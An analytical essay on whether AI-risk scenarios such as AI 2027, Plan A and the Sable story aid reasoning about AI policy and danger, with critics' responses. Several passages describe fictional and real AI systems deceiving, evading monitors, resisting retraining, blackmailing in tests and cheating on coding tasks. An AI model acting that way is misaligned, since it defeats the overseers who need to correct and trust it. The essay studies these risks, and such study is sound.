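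The post borrows another example from Gwern, who asks "Then what?" of people who want America to beat China to AGI. Suppose America wins by a year. It could spend that year sabotaging Chinese research, offer China a licence, or enjoy very fast economic growth until China catches up. The goal of winning the race doesn't settle which of these a president should do.

### A multinational project, worked through

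The post also mentions calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI. Some people who make these calls have a detailed plan, and others may have little more than the belief that democracy is good. To see how the test works, imagine a foreign minister who proposes that the world's democracies build advanced AI in one shared laboratory, starting in 2028.

The history has to begin by naming the members. Nearly all the leading companies are American, so the United States would need a reason to give other countries a vote over an industry that it can currently regulate alone. Perhaps its allies threaten to withhold equipment that chip factories need, but then the minister's friendly project would depend on coercion. The laboratory also needs researchers and models. If the companies keep theirs, the shared project is only one more competitor, and a late one, so some law must force them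 to hand their work over. By autumn the safety staff suspect that the newest model is hiding something, as OpenBrain's staff did with Agent-4. Whether any member can veto further training or the majority decides, members who are overruled have a motive to carry on secretly at home, and China, which isn't a member, continues its own work in either case.

The equilibrium test is meant to rule out saving the project by making every government patient and honest. A better solution is to let the members and China inspect one another's computers, but the monitoring equipment isn't ready yet, so the writer has to go back to an earlier chapter and have somebody develop it. The AI Futures Project did this when writing *AI 2040: Plan A*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best programmers. They realised that neither country would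 have a good way to check on the other, so they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story.

The minister's proposal was originally about who should build AI, but it is now about who can check on the builders. Plan A is much closer to this new version. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, each country regulates its own companies under Plan A, and other countries can verify what those companies do. There is no single global regulator.

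Alexander describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments can send every new chip to a data centre that both sides inspect. They use customer records to find an estimated 98.5 percent of the older chips. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and prefers an enforced tie to second place.

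The missing 1.5 percent shows why this much detail is useful. The team assumes that each side has hidden its share and is secretly using it to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that a cheat would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The agreement therefore has a deadline, because the cheat may get there first if the two countries haven't made AI safe within a decade or two. Someone who simply recommended a treaty would probably worry about it moving too fast, and might never notice this risk of moving too slowly.

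The legal chips cause a different problem because they pile up for as long as the deal lasts. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times the power makes it about ten times as fast. Suppose the step from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the countries signed. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, the same step would take about five weeks. To guard against this, the plan would fit the new data centres with kill switches that the rival can use. Alternatively, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. Kokotajlo calls this second mechanism "very dumb", but it is specific enough that readers who agree with him can say exactly what is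 wrong with it.

### Something exact to argue about

Outsiders often ask how a computer program could take over the world, and giving them a probability doesn't answer the question. When Kokotajlo surveyed the literature before *AI 2027*, he found estimates of when AGI would arrive, definitions of it, and essays for and against involving the government, but no account of how it all fitted together. *AI 2027* supplies one, in which a committee keeps using a suspect AI because a rival is two months behind. Readers may not believe this account, but it is a possible answer to the outsiders' question.

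*AI 2027* calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It notes that the American military still games out a war over Taiwan and finds the exercise useful. The comparison is a little generous, since generals have earlier wars to study, and *AI 2027* concedes that superhuman AI is a bigger departure from the past.

Kokotajlo makes the same demand of people who expect no disaster. He told Lawfare that if they think the world will muddle through, they should say what that would look like, and he suggested that it might look like *AI 2027*. The demand is fair, but his suggestion assumes that his own scenario is right.

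Details also let critics identify exactly what they disagree with. Lifland told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted readers to say which part they rejected and why. An exchange beneath the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* went much as he hoped. One critic objected that Plan A controls data centres but does nothing to stop researchers from discovering and publishing a method so efficient that nobody needs a data centre. Another commenter replied that the plan does try to slow such research. The critic then narrowed his complaint to publication, which he wanted governments to restrict and which Plan A requires. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Nobody changed sides, but within a few messages a general feeling that the plan was too weak had become a disagreement about whether to publish algorithms.

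### Coherent is not the same as likely

A scenario can reveal a bad plan, but writing one doesn't show that a plan is good or a prediction probable. The AI Futures Project concedes that a plausible story in which a policy works "isn't enough". It compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. The blueprint alone doesn't win the contract, but requiring one rules out some hopeless bidders.

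Comparing a scenario to a blueprint is useful, but a scenario can't be checked in the same way. An engineer who distrusts the builder can redo the structural calculations that come with a blueprint, but no such calculations exist for how the Chinese leadership would react to an American offer. A scenario writer chooses both the events and the rules that determine what follows from them, so a coherent story mainly shows that the writer's beliefs are consistent with one another.

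The liability example in the post has this weakness. The team adds a law to the world of *AI 2027* that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm, and finds that it wouldn't affect OpenBrain's choice about Agent-4. The law fails in the scenario the team chose, but they acknowledge that liability might work well in a world where the main danger is people misusing AI and the courts can still punish them. They reply that people can then argue about which scenario is more plausible, which is reasonable but leaves the hard question of likelihood unanswered.

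Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog found other weak points. One thought the equilibrium test useless for leaders who act on ego or whim, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The team replied that the test is a sanity check, and that a plan may depend on a president acting against his interests as long as its author gives some reason to think he will. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey. For example, a story in which someone orders a pause doesn't test anything if no one could actually give that order.

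Plan A makes one such assumption openly. As Astral Codex Ten explains, America makes only good choices because the scenario stipulates it, while everyone else follows their incentives and tries to thwart it when that benefits them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a policy would work if a government adopted it, but it doesn't show whether a government will. Kokotajlo treats that as a separate question. Although Plan A is the most detailed plan his team has written, he had put its chance of happening at 15 percent, and by August 2026 he had raised it to 18.

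The post lists other drawbacks of scenarios. A story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of, because it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Writers may also grow more confident merely because they have been specific, or become attached to one future and plan only for that. Other critics argue that such stories replace argument altogether.

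### Letting someone else play China

Someone writing a scenario alone decides what every side does, and may go easy on the plan without noticing. In a war game, other people play the opponents. Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as the step beyond scenario scrutiny, because it gives somebody the job of breaking the plan. His example was the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. As he tells it, the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. This exposed the plan's reliance on surprise, but the planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the real battle.

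The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the team's own four-hour game for 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team has run the game more than 30 times, with players including congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every game includes cyberattacks. Sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power.

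The games produced a wide range of results from one starting position, which is a useful corrective for anyone who has read only the published story. Most of them also end with superintelligence, but this is poor evidence that the real world will reach it, because the organisers chose a starting position in which AI research was already accelerating.

The games are better at producing ideas that the team had missed. Kokotajlo told Sun that his favourite came from players who asked their AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. The detector made a treaty between America and China much easier to enforce, since each side could ask the other's leaders every day whether they were cheating. The president then used it on his own staff and found that some were disloyal, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

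Evidence from outside the AI Futures Project supports the same conclusion. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that what players wanted the American government to do depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Players who thought the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. In an ordinary policy debate, the players might have argued for hours about the response without discovering that they disagreed about the definition. For a later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about a pandemic, with 119 participants, including senior officials.

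### Did the critics write their own?

Kokotajlo suggests that two people who disagree should each write a scenario, even a single page, and look for the point where the stories diverge. They may agree about the next three years and then find that one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. They would then know what they disagree about and roughly when they'll find out who was right. At one workshop, his group taped everyone's scenarios to a wall, ordered from fastest to slowest, and walked along it to look at them.

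The AI Futures Project offered the public $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people had entered the scenario contest and that most of the entries were very weak. In one entry, everything is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance.

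Kokotajlo especially wanted entries from optimists, but got little from them. Sam Altman of OpenAI published a blog post with dates, but Kokotajlo complained that it hardly discussed how to make AI safe or who would control it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has no dates and assumes that someone has solved alignment. Kokotajlo thinks the most detailed optimistic scenario in existence is therefore his own team's slowdown ending, which he finds ironic. Optimists could certainly write a better one, since that ending hands the world to a committee of ten to twenty people.

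More alternatives have appeared since. Kokotajlo praised one, *Europe 2031*, though he disagrees with parts of it. Policy organisations have also written sets of scenarios, for the kind of planning that *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends. Scenario scrutiny follows one plan through one history, whereas these sets let a planner compare several. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG's *AI Preparedness* then picks out twenty policies that do well in all five. GO-Science, the British government's science office, also wrote five for its *AI Scenarios 2030*, and left British policy out of them so that officials could add a policy and see what changed. Comparing several scenarios is probably the best protection against becoming attached to a single story,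 although a policy that suits every scenario may not do enough in the worst one.

Some people object to asking critics to write their own scenario. *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. An expert on chip factories may have a decisive point to make about them, but no opinion on who wins the 2028 election. If the standard answer to criticism is "write your own", that person may keep quiet. Defenders reply that detailed thinking about the future of AI is scarce, and that whoever has done the most of it is entitled to ask others for a much smaller effort. They compare the author to the one person who finally redecorates a neglected shared room, and who would like the people complaining about the colour to help paint. But a critic can be right about a flaw in a scenario without being able to write one.

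The AI Futures Project doesn't require critics to write a story of their own. It offers $100 for an error whether or not a story comes with it, and critics have made their objections without one. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, commented on a draft of *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who worried that China wouldn't join a pause, as evidence that the scenario would not win over the White House. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the team's constant talk of a race with China strengthens the idea that America must win one, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. Even after a year of writing out the details, the team hadn't settled whether serious American regulation should come before the deal with China. Kokotajlo said that perhaps it should have, since a country that already has such rules at home is more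 likely to get a deal.

Asking for a scenario is more reasonable when someone is recommending something. A minister who wants a multinational laboratory is asking other people to live with the results, and should be able to say what happens in the second year. Someone who only points out that the laboratory has no chips doesn't need to provide a scenario.

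## The case against: a story persuades without giving reasons

Eighteen years before the Sable story, Yudkowsky attacked the use of fiction to think about AI in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he tried to introduce the subject, people replied more than half the time by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake even though they didn't believe the films were true. He first named the mistake in a talk in 2003, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

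### Why a film is not evidence

Film-makers choose events that people will pay to watch. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity dies out suddenly, without warning and without a successor, although that may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots. A viewer could try to correct for this bias, but even a conscientious author can't put uncertainty into a plot, because the author has to decide what happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 percent.

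Starting from a story also skips most of the reasoning. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. For illustration, he treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, which makes it one of 2^100 possible futures, or about 10^30. Someone with 98 bits of evidence would have cut the possibilities to four, and would need only a little more to be nearly certain which was right. Almost all the evidence is needed to narrow the possibilities to those four, and a person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* hasn't done any of that narrowing.

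People can also remember a story as if it had happened. Those who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the machines were due to start their nuclear war. Yet they would ask Yudkowsky whether smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case from another planet. He once made the same mistake himself. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and then realised what he was saying. Because Tunç never existed, Yudkowsky could cite only Vinge's choice to write him that way, which is worth as much as Vinge's judgement on the subject, if that judgement was even the reason for the choice.

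### Does the Sable story pass his test?

Yudkowsky and Soares do better in one respect than the people who brought up *The Matrix*, because their story comes after chapters arguing that a superintelligence would have aims nobody chose and would win a fight with humanity. Readers can use those arguments to narrow the possibilities before Sable appears. By the rule Yudkowsky applied to Vinge, the decision to let Sable slip past its monitor is also some evidence, since it shows that two people who have worked on the subject for years find such an escape plausible, though a reader who already doubts their judgement learns nothing more from it.

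Their warning that the story isn't a prediction helps less than one might expect. The people who mentioned *The Matrix* didn't take it for a prediction either, and Yudkowsky argued that people can disbelieve a story and still treat it as a precedent.

Even readers who know the subject well can start treating a story as if it had happened. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, a novelist who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the book against a hostile review. Commenters then argued at length about what Sable had done, including whether it had invented its private way of thinking or Galvanic's engineers had built that in, and whether this was the first night it had wanted new skills. These were mostly fair questions about what the writers had assumed. But one participant guessed that earlier AIs in Sable's world had probably tried similar things, perhaps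 with a bit of success, even though there are no facts about that world beyond what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

The story can therefore illustrate the book's case without adding evidence for it. Readers can assess later critics' objections by imagining each criticized work without its story. If an objection still applies, the underlying argument has a problem; otherwise, the objection was about the fiction.

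### What carries the weight in *AI 2027*

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), Marcus calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction and argues that it relies on narrative techniques where it should rely on forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify those techniques.

Some of the techniques are common in thrillers. The President, for example, is troubled because flatterers have betrayed him before and he wonders whether the AIs will do the same. This detail makes him easy to picture but adds no information about AI. Other techniques make the scenario look like research. The clickable graphs and long trail of citations remind Marcus of Michael Crichton's novels. He complains that the opening claim, that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, comes with a graph and a list of credentials but no argument.

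He spends longest on what he calls literary indirection, which he finds wherever the story has to explain where a new AI comes from. Agent-2 improves because huge data centres full of its copies produce synthetic training data day and night. Marcus says this works for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to check synthetic data about a drone war between India and Pakistan or the effect of a 30 percent tariff on the world economy. The story moves on before the reader can ask about this. When Agent-3 is due, the subject changes to politics, and readers learn that the President and his advisers have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but not how the system works. Marcus also notices that the language starts out neutral and becomes more emotional and more human as the AIs gain power.

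The briefing is his best example. In it, invented officials vouch for an invented machine, and a reader who comes away a little more convinced has been swayed by the kind of testimony Yudkowsky warned about. The complaint about indirection is weaker. Anyone who could fully explain how to build Agent-3 would have invented it, so a forecaster has to work from trends in AI capabilities, as the team did with METR's measurements. (Marcus thinks METR's graph is flawed.) He also dismisses neuralese as something like *Star Trek*'s positronic brain, but the word has a definite meaning, and the team says how the story would change if the technique didn't arrive.

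Marcus then estimates the odds of the plot by assuming that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 1 in 26 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. This result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 20 figure. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the same calculation would give about 1 in 6. The steps also aren't independent, since in the story each AI helps to build the next one. And the calculation covers only this exact plot, while the team worries about losing control by any route. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that readers tend to misjudge the odds of a vivid scenario, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

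Marcus calls the appendix on when AI will surpass the best human programmers thoughtful. It gives three forecasts. In all three, superhuman coding might arrive much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and only one gives even odds of it arriving by 2027. Marcus complains that nobody would gather from the main text that the appendix shows only that it *could* arrive by then. He is right, and the fiction is at fault, because a reader of the appendix alone would see the wide range of dates at once. But he discusses just one of the five supporting forecasts, and the others cover some of what he says the team left out, including what goals the AIs might have. None of the five gives odds on the political events, such as a committee voting 6–4 or a president refusing China's offer because America is winning, so the only support for those is the story itself.

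A film has even less room for appendices, and Matt Reardon criticised the 80,000 Hours film of *AI 2027* mainly for not making an argument. He thought the channel did better with its next film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The makers chose a story because they wanted something that people would watch before they knew or trusted the channel, and they suspected that a film explaining why AI might be an existential risk would need more trust from viewers. One reader of their announcement had the opposite intuition, that viewers must take more on faith from a list of specific future events than from a general model with explicit assumptions. The makers were probably right that a story keeps people watching, but the reader was right that a general model gives them more reason to believe the claims. By that standard, Reardon's complaint is about the fiction, and the channel's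 later film of the Sable story, which set out to go through a whole argument, answered it better than any defence of the first film could.

### Aliens, Mink and the missing experiments

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025. They founded Mechanize, a startup that works on automating labour and develops virtual work environments, according to its launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. They begin the essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They would lose a lot if governments adopted the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which is a reason to check what they say about the book, though much of it is easy to check.

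They counted the words of fiction in the chapter that argues for misalignment, on which everything else in the book depends. It has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words of vignettes in which Galvanic trains an AI named Mink. In the same chapter, they found "effectively zero empirical research" showing that today's training methods produce alien motives.

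The vignettes can explain what it would mean for an AI to want something its makers never intended. They can't show that training has this result, because whoever invented Mink also decided what Mink would want. The chapter would still contain no experiments if Mink and the aliens were removed, so the gap is in the argument. The fiction makes that gap easier to miss, since a reader who has finished two entertaining stories may feel that the chapter has supported its claim.

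Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in the online supplement. They list six kinds of case, including Claude models that resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered everybody, and Grok's antisemitism. Mechanize's founders reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and that it is rare. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* thought it irrelevant whether AI is alien, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply by wanting different things from everyone else. That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the book's, as another reader pointed out, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject it.

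Other readers objected to the demand for experiments. They said some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to come from theory. They argued that if a person can work out how an AI might fake good behaviour to get through training, that is already a reason to worry that a cleverer AI will work it out too. They also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.

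Mechanize's founders had partly anticipated this. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it before a catastrophe. Otherwise, they say, it resembles the theory that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. Many motives are consistent with sharing cookies, and nobody takes the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence.

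The comparison is funny, but it relies on our long experience of colleagues, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. As in the race ending of *AI 2027*, good behaviour today fits both a safe AI and one that is waiting for its chance, so it doesn't settle the question for either the optimist or the pessimist. They have to argue about theory, and here the two sides do engage with each other, disagreeing about how learning works without needing a story. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce but ended up with people who love ice cream. The essay answers that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in it. Developers should therefore get something much closer to what they trained for.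 One Forum reader replied that gradient descent adjusts all those connections through a simple scoring rule and a simple update rule, both of which would easily fit in a strand of DNA, so developers have far less fine control than the essay implies.

Fiction does stand in for argument in the supplement's answer to people who expect AI to improve slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to enslaving unfriendly dragons. They say it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow up, because once fully grown they will look at one another, nod, and roast you. Mechanize's founders point out that since there are no dragons, no one knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. The supplement's answer contains no argument apart from the dragons. In the same 2007 essay, Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning arguing from imaginary evidence, and gave the example of someone who claims to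 be right because there *would* be a pot of gold at the end of the rainbow.

### The jump in the plot

Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible* (2025), is harder to attribute to self-interest, because she says she is seriously worried about superintelligence. She objects that the book depends on a sudden leap from ordinary AI to something unstoppable, which the Sable story depicts but the rest of the book hardly defends. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction. Without the leap, she argues, developers could learn from their failures with weaker systems, and the claim that humanity gets only one try would no longer follow.

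She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using facts about present-day AI only when it suits them. They make much of the fact that developers grow AIs through training instead of writing them line by line, and give this as a reason to expect strange values. But Yudkowsky expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers *would* write AIs by hand. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" and tells newcomers to read his old blog posts instead, where they will at least find the real argument. (They will also find the essay on fictional evidence.)

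Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book doesn't need the leap. Sable can't improve itself very much until people have already lost control, and he said the authors wrote it that way to show that their case doesn't rest on an intelligence explosion. He also argued that having only one try doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. If astronomers spotted an asteroid on course for Earth, engineers could use everything they already know about spacecraft, but they would still get only one chance to deflect it. He agreed that slow progress would help by giving researchers practice on easier problems, though none of that practice would be with an AI that could win.

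Collier conceded in the comments that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong term, but she stood by the rest of her criticism. Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape in a single night, and it gets past safeguards that had held every earlier model. According to the book, this is bound to happen because companies contain their AIs with shallow tricks, which an AI's deep capabilities will eventually beat. "This is a parable, not an argument," Collier wrote. Calling the safeguards shallow and the capabilities deep makes it obvious which will win, but she thought that choice of words was "just a decision about how to use adjectives".

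That objection is to the fiction, since in a story the author decides which safeguards hold. Collier's next objection raised a dispute that would exist even if nobody had written about Sable. Sable's defenders in the thread had stressed how much it has in common with real models, which also think about avoiding retraining and sometimes cheat. If Sable is only a stronger version of those models, Collier asked, why wouldn't studying their failures help to contain it? The defenders answered that researchers have been studying such failures for years and safeguards still keep breaking, which suggests that the problem is hard. Collier thought most of the failures had been fairly easy to fix once a company bothered.

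In the end the two were closer than their essays suggest. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms accepted that the book doesn't show that extinction is certain, and said he hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. They still disagreed, partly over whether the online supplement counts as part of the book. Harms kept sending readers there for the missing steps, while Collier wanted to judge the book's own text. The fullest version of the argument is more useful for deciding whether humanity is in danger. But the book alone is the better test of whether the story persuades people without giving them reasons, because someone who buys it in an airport reads the whole Sable story without the supplement.

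Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, separates the argument from the story more carefully than most, and some of his criticism is about how the humans in the story behave. By the time Galvanic finishes training Sable, AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics, yet there is no meaningful regulation. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and its researchers aren't cautious enough about the warning sign that Sable is thinking in a new language they can't yet make much sense of. Hundreds of companies adopt the model without asking questions. When intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. A plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting that an AI might be behind it. The plot depends on people not reacting as AI improves, but in a world with AIs that good, they would probably have had several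 scares already.

The story could easily include a more alert world. The book briefly imagines Galvanic warning the government, but foreign spies then steal a copy of the AI and run it less carefully. But the same assumption also appears outside the fiction. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the public may become alarmed before superintelligence arrives, and they doubt that this will make much difference because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says this claim would need a book of its own.

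## A third view: extinction stories point public attention the wrong way

A well-argued story could still do harm if it taught people to watch for the wrong thing. Some critics object more to the subject and imagery of extinction stories than to their reasoning. They say that familiar fiction limits what people can picture, that the prospect of extinction doesn't move anyone to act, and that talking about it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics often make these complaints together, but they are separate claims, and some have better evidence than others.

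### Robots, rebellion and a blue cat

In 2017 and 2018 a Cambridge research centre and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops on stories about AI, with more than 150 experts ranging from AI researchers to film scholars and politicians. Their report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), describes English-language stories as preoccupied with humanlike bodies and with extremes of hope and fear. It gives mostly practical reasons for this. Films need actors, so the machine gets a body. Plots need conflict, and a perfect world is dull. Studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers in a hurry illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator. In Japan, by contrast, the usual picture of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

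The Royal Society warned that "false fears may misdirect public debate" away from problems that are harder to turn into stories, such as bias in automated decisions, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. The warning was based on the judgement of workshop participants rather than on experiments. It also came four years before ChatGPT, and the view that much of the fiction concerned technology "decades if not centuries away" looks much less plausible now.

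Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had studied the stories' content more systematically. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a life without work, for instance, goes with the fear of becoming redundant. With Coughlan, a colleague from the BBC, they then asked the British public about all eight hopes and fears. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports that a quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. The researchers thought this might lead people to worry about armed killer robots instead of biased algorithms.

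Their survey, though, found more concern about over-reliance on machines and being replaced at work than about rebellion. Of the 1,078 people surveyed, 55 percent had heard that AI might make humans over-reliant on machines and replace them at work, and 51 percent were concerned about it. For the idea that the researchers labelled "uprising", the figures were 44 and 45 percent. The "uprising" statement said only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, which a person can believe without picturing a robot. Just 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI.

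People bring up science fiction more in longer conversations. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT and half after, and none from scientific or technical courses. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it.

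Students imagined bad futures easily and often took them straight from films. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly the present with fewer chores, with robots washing the dishes and people controlling their houses by voice. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. It narrowed a little in the later interviews, when students could draw on their own experience of chatbots.

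Hardly any of the students expected the films to come true. Most thought the films contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and placed the frightening parts 100 or 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like film plots. This is plausible, but a 2023 survey provides some evidence against it. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An earlier survey had found 59 percent in favour and 26 percent against, and the group wanted to know why people disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that only 2.9 percent of opponents mentioned science fiction. Far more said that other problems mattered more (36 percent) or that AI wasn't a threat yet (21.6 percent).

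A bare sentence about extinction may not remind people of films the way a story would. Still, the Budapest students said something close to "not yet". If films have an effect here, they may make the danger seem remote rather than ridiculous, though neither study can show that films are the cause.

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". Some experts extend the complaint to serious writers. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books and said that such stories make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

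### Losing control without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of losing control that readers of these stories might fail to picture, because it needs no sudden advance and no AI with a plan. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. Some of this is deliberate, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But much of it happens because these systems can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers.

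Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant managers replace their workers. As wages shrink, people can buy less, and companies have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less reason to represent them. Citizens could ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

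People might get richer for much of this time, through shares or a basic income, while losing their say over what happens. Later they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction even if each AI does what its developers intend. The supermarket chain that can't switch off its AI would be a small part of such a world.

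Being undramatic doesn't make an account more likely to be true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *AI 2027* assumes this too. Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why voters would put up with the change for so long. They answer that the pressures in one area spill over into the others, but nobody has been able to test this argument about incentives on a whole society.

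The oldest complaint about AI fiction, that it depicts robot armies, mostly doesn't apply to *AI 2027* or the Sable story. The complaint about villains does apply to Sable, which plans nearly everything that goes wrong. *AI 2027* also has a scheming AI, but in its race ending people hand over the economy mainly because Agent-5 is useful and makes money, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Yudkowsky and Soares sketched a slow opening for the Sable story but didn't use it.

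Slow stories are harder to write, but some exist. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", written decades before the term "artificial intelligence" was coined, imagines a humanity that depends on one vast machine for everything and worships it until it breaks down. A reader who knows only stories about scheming machines will probably look for signs of scheming, and may not think to ask how many decisions people still make for themselves.

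### Jobs, children and extinction in a message test

Some people who worry about extinction think it is the wrong subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want a popular movement for AI regulation. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI to mobilise people, and the other two work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think most people respond differently.

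The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to. On average, each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

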